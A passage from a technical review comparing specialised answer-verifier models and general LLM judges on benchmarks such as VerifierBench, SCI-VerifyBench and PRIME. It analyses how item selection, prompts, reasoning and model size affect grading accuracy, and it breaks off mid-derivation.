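| GPT-4o | 80.0 / 81.9 | 63.7 / 37.0 | 86.8 / 35.4 | 67.2 / 11.0 |

On multiple-choice questions, the smallest xVerify model did as well as the 3B CompassVerifier and better than GPT-4.1. It was weaker on answers that a judge has to compare piece by piece, which are rare in its training data.

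On formulas, the 3B verifier and GPT-4.1 made almost the same number of errors, yet their F1 scores differ by 34.5 points. The published scores imply that between 93 and 120 of the formula responses were correct. GPT-4.1 accepted about 16 of these, and the 3B verifier accepted about 72. But the verifier also accepted about 55 more wrong formulas than GPT-4.1 did, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. GPT-4o accepted only about seven correct formulas.

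F1 ignores correct rejections, so it makes a strict judge look worse than accuracy does. This affects Liu and colleagues' main claim about small models, which is that their 3B verifier beats GPT-4.1 by 10.6 points of F1. The verifier's lead in average accuracy is 3.9 points. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate on sequences and about four points more accurate on short text answers. The 3B verifier's lead came mainly from multiple choice, numerical answers and answers with several parts.

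### Telling invalid responses from incorrect ones

In one test item labeled "invalid", the model's response stops partway through working out how a falling droplet of molten lead cools. An evaluator who sees many such cases may need to raise the length limit.

When judges also had to tell invalid responses from incorrect ones, the average accuracy of CompassVerifier 32B fell by 1.4 points to 89.4%, while GPT-4.1 fell by 6.7 points to 74.4% and GPT-4o by 8.7 points to 67.7%. Liu and colleagues found that general models often failed to notice repetition and cut-off text. GPT-4o must also have called some merely incorrect responses invalid, because its accuracy fell by 8.7 points and only 7% of the items are invalid.

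### How the choice of items lowers some scores

The filter put the Qwen2.5 models at a disadvantage. If three judges disagree on whether a response is correct, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on a test made only of such cases cannot exceed 67%, however good they are on ordinary responses. This limit is approximate for VerifierBench, because Math-Verify could also cause a disagreement and the final test used a fixed prompt. The three models averaged 59.7%.

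Qwen2.5-72B did not vote in the filtering, but it belongs to the same family as the smaller models that did and probably shares some of their weaknesses. The filter also put DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage, because the test favours responses on which its judgments were inconsistent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are fairer comparisons because they were not used in the filtering. The 3B verifier beat GPT-4.1 by 3.9 points and GPT-4o by 8.6, compared with 18.4 for Qwen2.5-72B.

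The filter also makes differences between judges look larger than they would be in normal use. Suppose one response in 50 is as hard as those in VerifierBench, and two judges both grade all the others correctly. A 25-point gap between them on the hard responses would then be a gap of only half a point in overall accuracy.

CompassVerifier also had the advantage of training on synthetic examples of the kinds of mistakes found in the test, graded by the annotators' rules. Liu and colleagues say that no test item appears in the training data, but the error patterns behind these examples came from the annotation work that produced the test. The general models' prompt covered only some of the annotators' rules, leaving out, for example, the one about unsimplified formulas. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few out-of-distribution tests.

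### The retest with written reasoning

The ban on reasoning was a more serious handicap for the general models. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reran VerifierBench and let the general models analyse each response before giving a verdict. The specialised verifiers kept their usual prompts and gave direct verdicts.

The published averages from the two tests are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues give the four subject areas equal weight, although mathematics makes up 32% of the items and is the hardest. If every item counts equally, CompassVerifier 32B's score drops from 90.8% to 89.9%, the same as in the retest. The table uses this item-weighted accuracy for both tests.

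| Judge | First test, all direct verdicts | Retest, general models reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 91.8% |
| xVerify 8B | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The general models gained between 17 and 27 points. The verifiers work as a control because they gave direct verdicts both times. Their scores changed by about two points at most, so small differences in how the two teams ran the test cannot explain the general models' gains.

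GPT-5 scored 1.9 points higher than CompassVerifier 32B, or about 2.5 standard errors if the items are independent. GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model from 2026, scored 0.9 points higher than CompassVerifier 32B when every item counts equally, which is little more than one standard error. Zhao and colleagues compare 90.77% for GPT-5.4-Mini with 90.80% for CompassVerifier 32B, but the CompassVerifier figure is an average over subject areas, while the GPT-5.4-Mini figure counts every item equally.

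### Differences between the two prompts

The retest allowed reasoning but also changed the prompt. The original prompt contains general rules: the reference answer is always right, only the final answer counts, and different wording is acceptable if the meaning is the same. Its instructions about the output conflict, with the first requiring a single letter and a later one requiring a word such as "CORRECT".

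Zheng and colleagues used a much more specific prompt. It instructs the judge to check algebra step by step and, if in doubt, to try several numerical values. The judge should also allow for rounding and accept the parts of an answer in any order unless the question specifies one. The prompt's examples of equivalent expressions include a fraction and its partial-fraction form. These instructions address the types of answer on which the general models had done worst.

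Changing the prompt can affect a model's score even when the model doesn't reason before giving its verdict. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of about 1,000 difficult items from another team, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with one direct-verdict prompt and 63.0% with another.

But reasoning also helps on its own. Zheng and colleagues wrote another version of their prompt with nearly the same rules and examples but no written analysis. When they compared direct and reasoned verdicts on VerifierBench, reasoning raised accuracy for models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-72B's 19-point gain between the two tests therefore reflects both reasoning and a better prompt.

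The choice of items probably also enlarged that gain. VerifierBench consists of responses on which direct verdicts from Qwen2.5 models had conflicted, so almost any other way of prompting these models should do better on them. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose by only 6.7 points, from 78.5% with the better direct prompt to 85.2% with reasoning.

### How much of the lead came from training

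Training clearly made the verifiers better at direct verdicts. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 63.8% before training and 90.8% after it. The 7B model gained slightly more. These gains of 27 to 30 points are specific to a test selected partly using the untrained models, but they do not depend on any difference in size or model family.

The lead over general models that may reason is much smaller:

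| Comparison | Lead in the first test | Lead in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 32B over Qwen2.5-72B | 26.5 points | 7.3 points |
| CompassVerifier 32B over Qwen3-235B | 18.1 points | 1.5 points |
| CompassVerifier 7B over Qwen3-8B | 28.0 points | 0.0 points |

By this measure, the ban on reasoning and the weaker prompt account for 72% of the lead over Qwen2.5-72B, 92% of the lead over Qwen3-235B and all of the lead over Qwen3-8B. Training added at most the rest, between zero and seven points depending on the model, beyond what reasoning and a good prompt can provide. Some of that may reflect familiarity with the annotators' rules.

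CompassVerifier is based on Qwen2.5, an older family than Qwen3, so the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is the best guide to the value of training. In the retest, the 3B verifier scored 82.4% using a single token per verdict, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 82.6% when it reasoned first. Training had brought the verifier level with a model 24 times its size. That is a considerable achievement, but it does not show that the verifier outperforms large general models at their best.

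A general model can also learn grading rules without any change to its weights. Zhao and colleagues used errors on a separate set of 5,000 examples to improve GPT-5.4-Mini's prompt and to write small programs for cases that code can decide safely. The new prompt raised its accuracy on VerifierBench from 90.8% to 91.7%, and the programs raised it to 93.1%. The programs decided 31% of the items and corrected 41 of the model's errors. This suggests that a verifier's training partly teaches it rules that a developer could write down.

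### The effect of size on trained verifiers

The comparison between the CompassVerifier models avoids most of these problems. All three started from Qwen2.5, were trained on the same data and gave direct verdicts. With every item counted equally, accuracy rose from 84.5% at 3B to 86.7% at 7B and 89.9% at 32B. The 32B model made about 284 errors, 35% fewer than the 3B model's 438. The accuracy gap between these two models is about six standard errors, or more than three if related questions increase the standard error as much as Miller found on MGSM. In the retest, the gap was 7.5 points.

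The xVerify models levelled off above 7B on VAR, but CompassVerifier kept improving up to 32B. This is probably due to the difficulty of the items, since the gains depended heavily on the type of answer. From 3B to 32B, accuracy rose by 12.8 points on answers with several parts, 11.1 on formulas and 9.6 on short text, but only half a point on multiple choice, much as in the xVerify experiment. So a larger verifier is most useful when the judge has to make several comparisons or recognize an unfamiliar expression.

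More parameters did not make up for missing training examples. On VerifierBench, xVerify 8B averaged only one point more than xVerify 0.5B (80.8% against 79.8%), although the two also come from different model families. The 3B CompassVerifier scored higher than both.

Reasoning also made size matter less among general models. Qwen3-235B led Qwen3-8B by 13 points with direct verdicts but by less than three in the retest with reasoning, where Qwen3-4B reached 84.4%. A small model can work through a comparison step by step in writing when it cannot make that comparison in one step. Zheng and colleagues combined training with reasoning in SCI-Verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason before each verdict. It scored 92.4%, 2.5 points more than CompassVerifier 32B.

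## SCI-Verifier and answers in unfamiliar forms

xVerify and CompassVerifier learned mainly from answers to common benchmark questions. Scientific answers take more forms: a length may come in different units, or a molecule under a different name. Zheng and colleagues built SCI-VerifyBench to test judges on such answers, and trained two SCI-Verifier models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to grade them. On this test SCI-Verifier matched GPT-5, and the 8B model beat CompassVerifier 32B by eight points. Later tests with other prompts and other questions removed most of that lead.

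### Rewriting the reference answer

SCI-VerifyBench has 2,500 items, 500 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. In each field, 350 items are real responses from language models. The other 150 are reference answers that a model tried to rewrite in another form. The judge has to decide whether the new form is still correct.

Suppose the reference answer is (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)) and the rewrite is 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2). To compare them, a judge can put the rewrite over a common denominator:

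3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2) = (3(x − 2) − (x + 1))/((x + 1)(x − 2)) = (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2))

Substituting a number is a quicker check. At x = 0 both expressions equal 3.5, which doesn't prove that they are the same, though a mismatch would have proved that they differ. In physics, many rewrites only change the units. For a distance of 7.16 mm between two spectral lines, the examples include 0.00716 m and 7160 µm.

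Some of the rewriting instructions were loose. They allowed approximations, such as x − x³/6 for sin x, and listed "80–90%" and "high yield" as equivalents of a chemical yield of 85%. One chemistry question asks for a molecule's SMILES string, which encodes its structure as text, and the sample rewrites include the chemical name already given in the question.

Human experts then labelled the rewrites, counting two answers as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. By this rule an approximation should fail, because nobody can recover the exact expression from it. The chemical name should pass, although it doesn't answer the question. A judge can therefore be marked wrong for missing a valid transformation or for applying a reasonable rule that differs from the annotators'.

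### Short reasoning, then reinforcement learning

SCI-Verifier starts from the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have not been trained as assistants. Its 14,000 training items come from the same collection as the test items but do not overlap with them. Language models supplied most of the labels.

In the first training stage, distillation, large models wrote out their reasoning on the training items, and Zheng and colleagues kept only useful, concise examples. For large models that think at length before answering, they kept only the closing summary. The small model then learned to write similar short explanations followed by a verdict.

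The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verifier grades the same item several times and receives a reward R for each attempt. Training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R))/std(R)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If three attempts out of four are right, training discourages the wrong one three times as strongly as it encourages each right one. The verifier learns little from items that are too easy or too hard, so the method filters them out.

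The reward also includes a length penalty, which is zero up to a set length, then grows in proportion to the excess, and becomes infinite beyond a second limit. The items in this stage are split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, so the verifier can't gain by favouring one verdict.

Zheng and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. Training on the large models' full reasoning made the verifier's output much longer but no more accurate. Training on the same data without the reasoning substantially reduced accuracy. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model also did badly, probably because the model had not yet learned how to grade. Comparing scientific answers seems to require only a few written reasoning steps.

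### Results on SCI-VerifyBench

The table shows each judge's accuracy and the average number of tokens it wrote per verdict. An asterisk marks judges that helped select the test items.

| Judge | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | All | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier 8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 491 |
| SCI-Verifier 4B | 86.2% | 77.4% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 485 |
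| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 84.9% | 385 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8% | 67.8% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 81.2% | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 76.6% | 67.4% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 78.6% | 364 |
| CompassVerifier 32B* | 77.4% | 67.6% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 78.0% | 212 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4% | 61.0% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 4,601 |
| xVerify 8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 1 |
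| Qwen3-4B | 73.2% | 59.8% | 79.4% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 1,467 |
| GPT-oss-20B* | 71.0% | 54.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 523 |

SCI-Verifier 8B beat GPT-5 by 34 items, or 1.4 standard errors, and the 4B version beat GPT-5 by 12. Zheng and colleagues reasonably describe the performance as comparable. GPT-oss-120B did better than both versions in chemistry, contrary to their claim that SCI-Verifier outperformed the open models in every discipline.

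GPT-5 had the most trouble with the rewrites, scoring below 50% on them in mathematics and physics. If these figures cover the 150 rewrites in each field, at least 76 of its 87 errors in mathematics were on rewrites, and it graded more than 96% of the real responses correctly. SCI-Verifier did much better on the rewrites, but it had trained on other rewrites made with the same instructions, so they were more familiar to it than to GPT-5.

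### Which models selected the items

Zheng and colleagues had five models grade the candidate items and kept only the items on which the models disagreed. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GPT-oss-20B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 and CompassVerifier 32B. As on VerifierBench, this selection limited the models' average accuracy, here to at most 80%. They averaged 76.0% on the finished test.

CompassVerifier 32B was therefore at a disadvantage compared with GPT-5, xVerify and SCI-Verifier. It is fairer to compare it with the other models used for the selection, such as Llama 3.3 70B. In the same paper, CompassVerifier led Llama by ten points on VerifierBench but trailed it by 0.6 points on SCI-VerifyBench.

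Selection doesn't explain all the low scores, since xVerify 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B weren't used to select the test items and still scored between 74% and 76%. But selection may have lowered the Qwen3 scores indirectly. Two of the five models used for selection are from the Qwen family and CompassVerifier is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, so the test may contain many items that Qwen models tend to get wrong.

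GPT-5 had no vote either, so the selection did not lower its score directly, but it did leave an unusually hard set of rewrites. The models produced about 2,500 rewrites per field, from which Zheng and colleagues selected 150 for the test, favoring items on which the experts had contradicted the models. A score below 50% on this selected 6% does not show how often GPT-5 misjudges equivalent answers in ordinary use.

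### Higher scores when others ran the test

Other teams have since run SCI-VerifyBench and found much smaller differences between judges. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) tested several of the same models and averaged the scores over three runs. The CompassVerifier scores below are for verdicts given with reasoning.

| Judge | Zheng and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
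| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 85.9% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 78.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 70.3% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| xVerify 8B | 75.2% | 78.1% |

Every score rose, and GPT-oss-20B gained almost 15 points. The cause is unclear, but differences in the prompts and in how the two teams extracted verdicts from the judges' output could each account for part of the rise. The higher figures are probably not a fluke, because Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B on this test in 2026 and got 83.6%.

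CompassVerifier 32B's score is now within a point of SCI-Verifier 8B's original 86.3%. SCI-Verifier might also have gained under the new conditions, but Feng and colleagues did not test it. CompassVerifier still led GPT-oss-20B by only half a point, compared with 6.5 points on VerifierBench. GPT-4o (86.0%) and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (87.5%) both scored higher than CompassVerifier. xVerify 8B scored lowest of all the judges compared.

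Newer general models do not have a large lead on this test either. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 86.8% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, below o3's 2025 score.

### Does model size matter here?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that model scale does not decisively affect verification. Their Qwen3 results support this, with accuracy of 74.4% at 4 billion parameters, 74.5% at 8 billion and 75.6% at 235 billion, a total gain of about one standard error.

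Zheng and colleagues' GPT-oss results fit less well, because the 120B model beat the 20B model by 10.8 points. Some of this gap arose because they had used the 20B model, but not the 120B model, to help select the items. The 20B model also gained 7.8 points with a different prompt.

Feng and colleagues' figures support the claim that model size matters little on SCI-VerifyBench, but not that it matters little for grading in general. They tested five Qwen3 models of four sizes on SCI-VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) notes that VerifyBench-Hard also consists of cases on which strong models disagreed.

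| Qwen3 model | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 8B | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| 32B | 83.5% | 85.2% |
| 4B (July 2025 version) | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| 235B (July 2025 version) | 82.6% | 87.7% |

On VerifyBench-Hard, accuracy rose by 4.9 points from 4B to 32B among the original versions, and by 3.6 points from 4B to 235B among the July 2025 versions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that size has little effect because verification depends mainly on prior knowledge. But larger models usually know more, so if that were the reason, size should have a larger effect. Perhaps many of the remaining errors on SCI-VerifyBench are disagreements about what counts as equivalent, which a larger model can't settle without knowing the annotators' rules.

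Exact calculation helped verifiers more than extra parameters did. Feng and colleagues' verifiers that give direct verdicts scored 85.9% with 4 billion parameters and 86.4% with 32 billion. Another of their 4B verifiers, which could run Python code and convert units, scored 89.7% while writing only 95 tokens per verdict. The tools may not account for the whole gain, because this verifier also reasons and was trained with reinforcement learning.

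Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding small checking programs to models without retraining them. On SCI-VerifyBench, the programs raised GPT-5.4-Mini's score from 86.8% to 89.9% and Qwen3-4B's from 83.6% to 86.4%. With the programs, Qwen3-4B almost matched GPT-5.4-Mini's score without them.

### SCI-Verifier on questions from other sources

SCI-Verifier 4B and the general model Qwen3-4B share the same base model, so comparing them shows what the verifier's special training adds. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both on 2,530 responses to university-level problems in science and engineering. To select these, they had GPT-oss-120B grade each candidate response eight times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Eighteen experts then labelled the responses. None of the specialised verifiers was used in the selection.

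The table adds PRIME to the three tests that Zheng and colleagues used. The last column shows Qwen3-4B's scores with the prompt that Zhao and colleagues developed from a judge's earlier mistakes.

| Test | SCI-Verifier 4B | Qwen3-4B, same study | Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-VerifyBench | 85.4% | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| VerifierBench | 92.4% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 88.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
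| PRIME | 88.2% | 86.4% | not tested |

The verifier led by 11 points on the test built from the same collection as its training data, but by only 1.7 points on PRIME. With the better prompt, Qwen3-4B came within two points of the verifier on SCI-VerifyBench and beat it on VerifyBench-Hard. Much of the benefit of special training seems to depend on the type of data and how well the general model is prompted.

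On PRIME, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B that always reasons at length scored 90.2%, two points more than SCI-Verifier. CompassVerifier 32B scored 88.7% and xVerify 9B scored 84.9%. The best general models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 91.8% and GPT-5.2 at 91.6%, both with reasoning. GPT-5.2's lead over CompassVerifier is more than three standard errors if the items are independent.

Wang and colleagues also scored the judges on a stricter task, in which a response passes only if its reasoning is sound and its final answer is correct. SCI-Verifier fell to 74.3% and CompassVerifier 32B to 73.3%, while GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%. The verifiers had learned to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. They also ran with their usual prompts, while the general models' prompt asked for both checks. A specialised verifier may need new training to apply a grading rule that a general model can follow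 from its prompt.

### What happens when the prompt changes

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much each judge depends on its prompt. They replaced the default prompt with xVerify's, adapted to allow reasoning.

| Judge | SCI-VerifyBench, default | SCI-VerifyBench, changed | VerifyBench-Hard, default | VerifyBench-Hard, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier 4B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
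| SCI-Verifier 8B | 86.3% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 76.9% | 74.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 78.0% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 70.3% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 78.2% | 76.7% | 88.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.6% | 77.0% | 86.8% | 81.0% |

SCI-Verifier lost less than a point on either test. On VerifyBench-Hard, the other judges lost between 3.6 and 13.3 points, and the larger CompassVerifier and Qwen3 models lost less than the smaller ones. On SCI-VerifyBench, the new prompt helped some of the other judges. If each judge uses the prompt that gives it the higher score, SCI-Verifier 8B's lead over CompassVerifier 32B shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.3.

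Liu and colleagues had earlier tried a similar change on VerifyBench-Hard, replacing each judge's usual prompt with the one supplied with the benchmark. CompassVerifier 32B's score fell from 89.7% to 86.8%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 81.8% to 78.6%. xVerify has no score because it did not follow the new instructions. It had been trained on a single prompt format, whereas CompassVerifier had been trained on varied instructions. A verifier like xVerify is therefore best used with the prompt it was trained on.

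### Strict and lenient judges

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the kinds of error that specialised and general judges make. Its test is separate from VerifyBench-Hard and has about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all answered by one model, QwQ-32B.

The results below are for judges that saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall. The precision and false positive rates are estimates based on those figures and the overall share of correct responses, which is 45%.

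| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 8B | 90.1% | 85.5% | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.1% | 93.7% | 87% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 90.3% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 90.8% | 78% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.9% | 93.5% | 73% | 28% |
| General-Verifier | 79.0% | 93.0% | 70% | 32% |

xVerify was stricter than the general models. It accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones, especially in mathematics, where its recall was only 55.8%. In chemistry its recall was 96.5%, so its strictness probably reflects trouble with mathematical notation more than a general reluctance to accept answers.

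General-Verifier, the specialised verifier from *General-Reasoner*, was the most lenient judge in the table, although Li and colleagues describe specialised verifiers as strict and general models as inclusive. How strict a verifier is may depend on what it was trained on rather than on specialisation itself. Size does not explain the differences among the Qwen3 models, since the 14B version was more accurate than the 32B one. All the judges received xVerify's prompt, which probably favoured xVerify, since some general models did much worse with a version of it on VerifyBench-Hard.

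At these error rates, a model that answered half of such questions correctly would score about 46% when graded by xVerify 8B, 56% by Qwen3-8B and 63% by General-Verifier.

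## A 210-million-parameter classifier as judge

xVerify, CompassVerifier and SCI-Verifier all generate text, even when they stop after a single token. In April 2026, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues published BERT-as-a-Judge, an encoder classifier with 210 million parameters that generates none. On the tasks it had trained on, it matched the test labels slightly more often than general models about 60 times its size. On new tasks it fell slightly behind them. The test labels came from the same model that had labelled its training data, so part of its score may be imitation.

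### How the classifier turns three texts into a probability

The classifier reads the question, the response and the reference answer as one sequence of tokens. In most generative models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In an encoder, every token can draw on every other token in both directions. A final layer reduces the result to a single number z, and the sigmoid function turns z into the probability p that the response is correct:

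p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The judge accepts the response if p is at least 0.5. In training, each example has a label y, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The training process adjusts the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a correct response, L is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

An encoder is cheaper to run because it finishes once it has read the input. A generative judge reads the same input, then needs another pass through its weights for each further token it writes. With a direct verdict of a few tokens this difference is small, and most of the saving comes from the classifier's size. It takes about 200 milliseconds per response on the processor of an Apple M1 computer, or roughly 300 responses a minute without a graphics card. (The paper's own compute comparison counts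 only generated tokens, which leaves out the cost of reading.)

Encoders also seem well suited to this kind of task. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and generative models on the same data with the same recipe. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter generative model, even after the generative model had received extra encoder-style training.

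The idea of using an encoder to match answers is several years old. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained the encoder BERT on 9,090 human judgements of whether one short answer could replace another. Its judgements matched people's on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 54.7% for exact string matching. But it compared short answers that a program had extracted from a passage, and all its training examples came from one dataset, SQuAD. *CFMatch* (2024) criticises this narrow training. Bulian and colleagues noticed that their model tended to accept answers that added details, even though those details could be false.

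BERT-as-a-Judge reads the whole response, so it also has to find the final answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues started from EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, and trained it on Nemotron-Super-v1.5's labels for about a million responses by 36 open models on seven tasks. One pass through the data took about 20 GPU hours. When trained on 100,000 examples for 2 GPU hours, the classifier did about as well on multiple-choice and mathematics tasks as it did with the full data. More data mainly helped with questions about a passage of text.

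### What string matching gets wrong

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues first measured how badly string matching grades the 36 models, which range from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The 15 tasks cover multiple choice, mathematics and context extraction, where the answer is in a given passage. They prompted the models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A script looked for this line and compared the answer with the reference, using a different rule for each type of task.

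On the MATH problems, 92% of Llama 3 70B's responses lacked a line that the script could read, which made its measured accuracy 73 points too low. Qwen3-32B nearly always wrote the line on multiple-choice tasks, but the script often failed to match what followed, probably because the model wrote more than the letter. It lost 24 points on average and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 26 places.

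Other models rose in the ranking without improving. Gemma 3 4B gained about six places on multiple choice although its score hardly changed. Larger models tended to follow the format more reliably, but they did not always lose fewer points. On multiple choice, Qwen3-4B lost 3 points, while the 14B and 32B versions lost 19 and 24.

Matching was hardest in context extraction, where all 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models lost between 12 and 31 points. Even models that always wrote the final line lost points, often because their answers were longer than the reference.

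Some of these failures are specific to the script, which searched for one phrase. A program that accepted other wordings could have recovered many of Llama 3 70B's answers, but evaluators would have to notice each variation and write a rule for it.

### Comparison with larger judges

The table gives each judge's agreement with Nemotron's labels, averaged over the 36 models. All the generative judges gave direct verdicts. "Reject all" is the score of a program that rejects every response.

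| Task | Reject all | String matching | Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 23.8% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 15.1% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MMLU | 38.0% | 88.1% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| HotpotQA | 29.0% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 46.5% | 72.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
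| GSM8K | 26.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MATH | 39.8% | 73.3% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| **Average, tasks in training** | **31.2%** | **83.0%** | **93.5%** | **93.8%** | **94.4%** | **95.7%** |
| GPQA | 68.2% | 86.5% | 82.0% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.7% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 48.4% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
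| CoQA | 23.5% | 67.0% | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 39.8% | 77.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 80.2% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.6% | 91.6% | 86.3% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| ASDiv | 18.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| **Average, new tasks** | **52.5%** | **85.0%** | **89.3%** | **92.9%** | **93.7%** | **92.8%** |

(The GPQA figure for string matching is the average of the 36 separate model scores. The paper's summary gives 68.0%, apparently a misprint.)

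On the seven tasks in its training data, the classifier led Gemma 3 12B by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B by 1.9. Much of this lead came from SQuAD-v2, and without that task its lead over Gemma would be 0.2 points. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and the classifier may have learned in training how Nemotron grades them.

On the eight new tasks, the classifier beat Qwen3-14B only on CoQA. Its largest deficit was on DROP, where it trailed Gemma by 4.3 points and even the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B by 2.3. DROP often requires counting or arithmetic over a passage. On GPQA, the classifier trailed Qwen3-14B by 1.8 points. A model with 210 million parameters can therefore come close to general models of 12 to 14 billion on this kind of grading, but its lead over them doesn't extend to new tasks.

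The comparison with the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture, because both models were trained on the same dataset. Qwen3-0.6B did worse than the classifier on 12 of the 15 tasks, by up to 11.5 points (on GPQA). But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave both models the same amount of training compute, and Qwen3-0.6B is almost three times as large, so it probably trained on only about a third as many examples.

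Being an encoder does not by itself make a model a good judge. BLEURT, an older encoder that scores the similarity of two texts, came within half a point of "reject all" on every task, which suggests that almost all its scores fell below the 0.5 cut-off. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) offers similar evidence from quality ratings. A DeBERTa encoder trained to judge had a correlation of 0.75 with the reference scores, while one trained only to recognise whether one sentence implies another had a correlation of −0.36. JudgeLM, which had already done badly on the xVerify data, averaged 59% on the same tasks as BLEURT, even in its 33-billion-parameter version.

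Among untrained general models, accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters, and written reasoning did not improve it. On VerifierBench, reasoning and a better prompt together added at least 17 points. The results probably differ because VerifierBench consists mostly of disputed cases, while the responses here are ordinary ones that a direct verdict usually gets right. Errors in Nemotron's labels may also hide some improvement.

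### How much of the score is imitation?

Nemotron's 97.5% agreement with people is an average over all tasks. On ARC-Easy, their agreement was 96.9%, and the classifier agreed with Nemotron on 99.7% of the responses. If the human labels are right, the classifier's accuracy on that task is at most 97.2%.

More generally, let A be the judge's agreement with the teacher, ρ the teacher's agreement with people, and c the share of the teacher's mistakes that the judge repeats. The judge gets undeserved credit for the mistakes it repeats and loses credit for those it avoids, so

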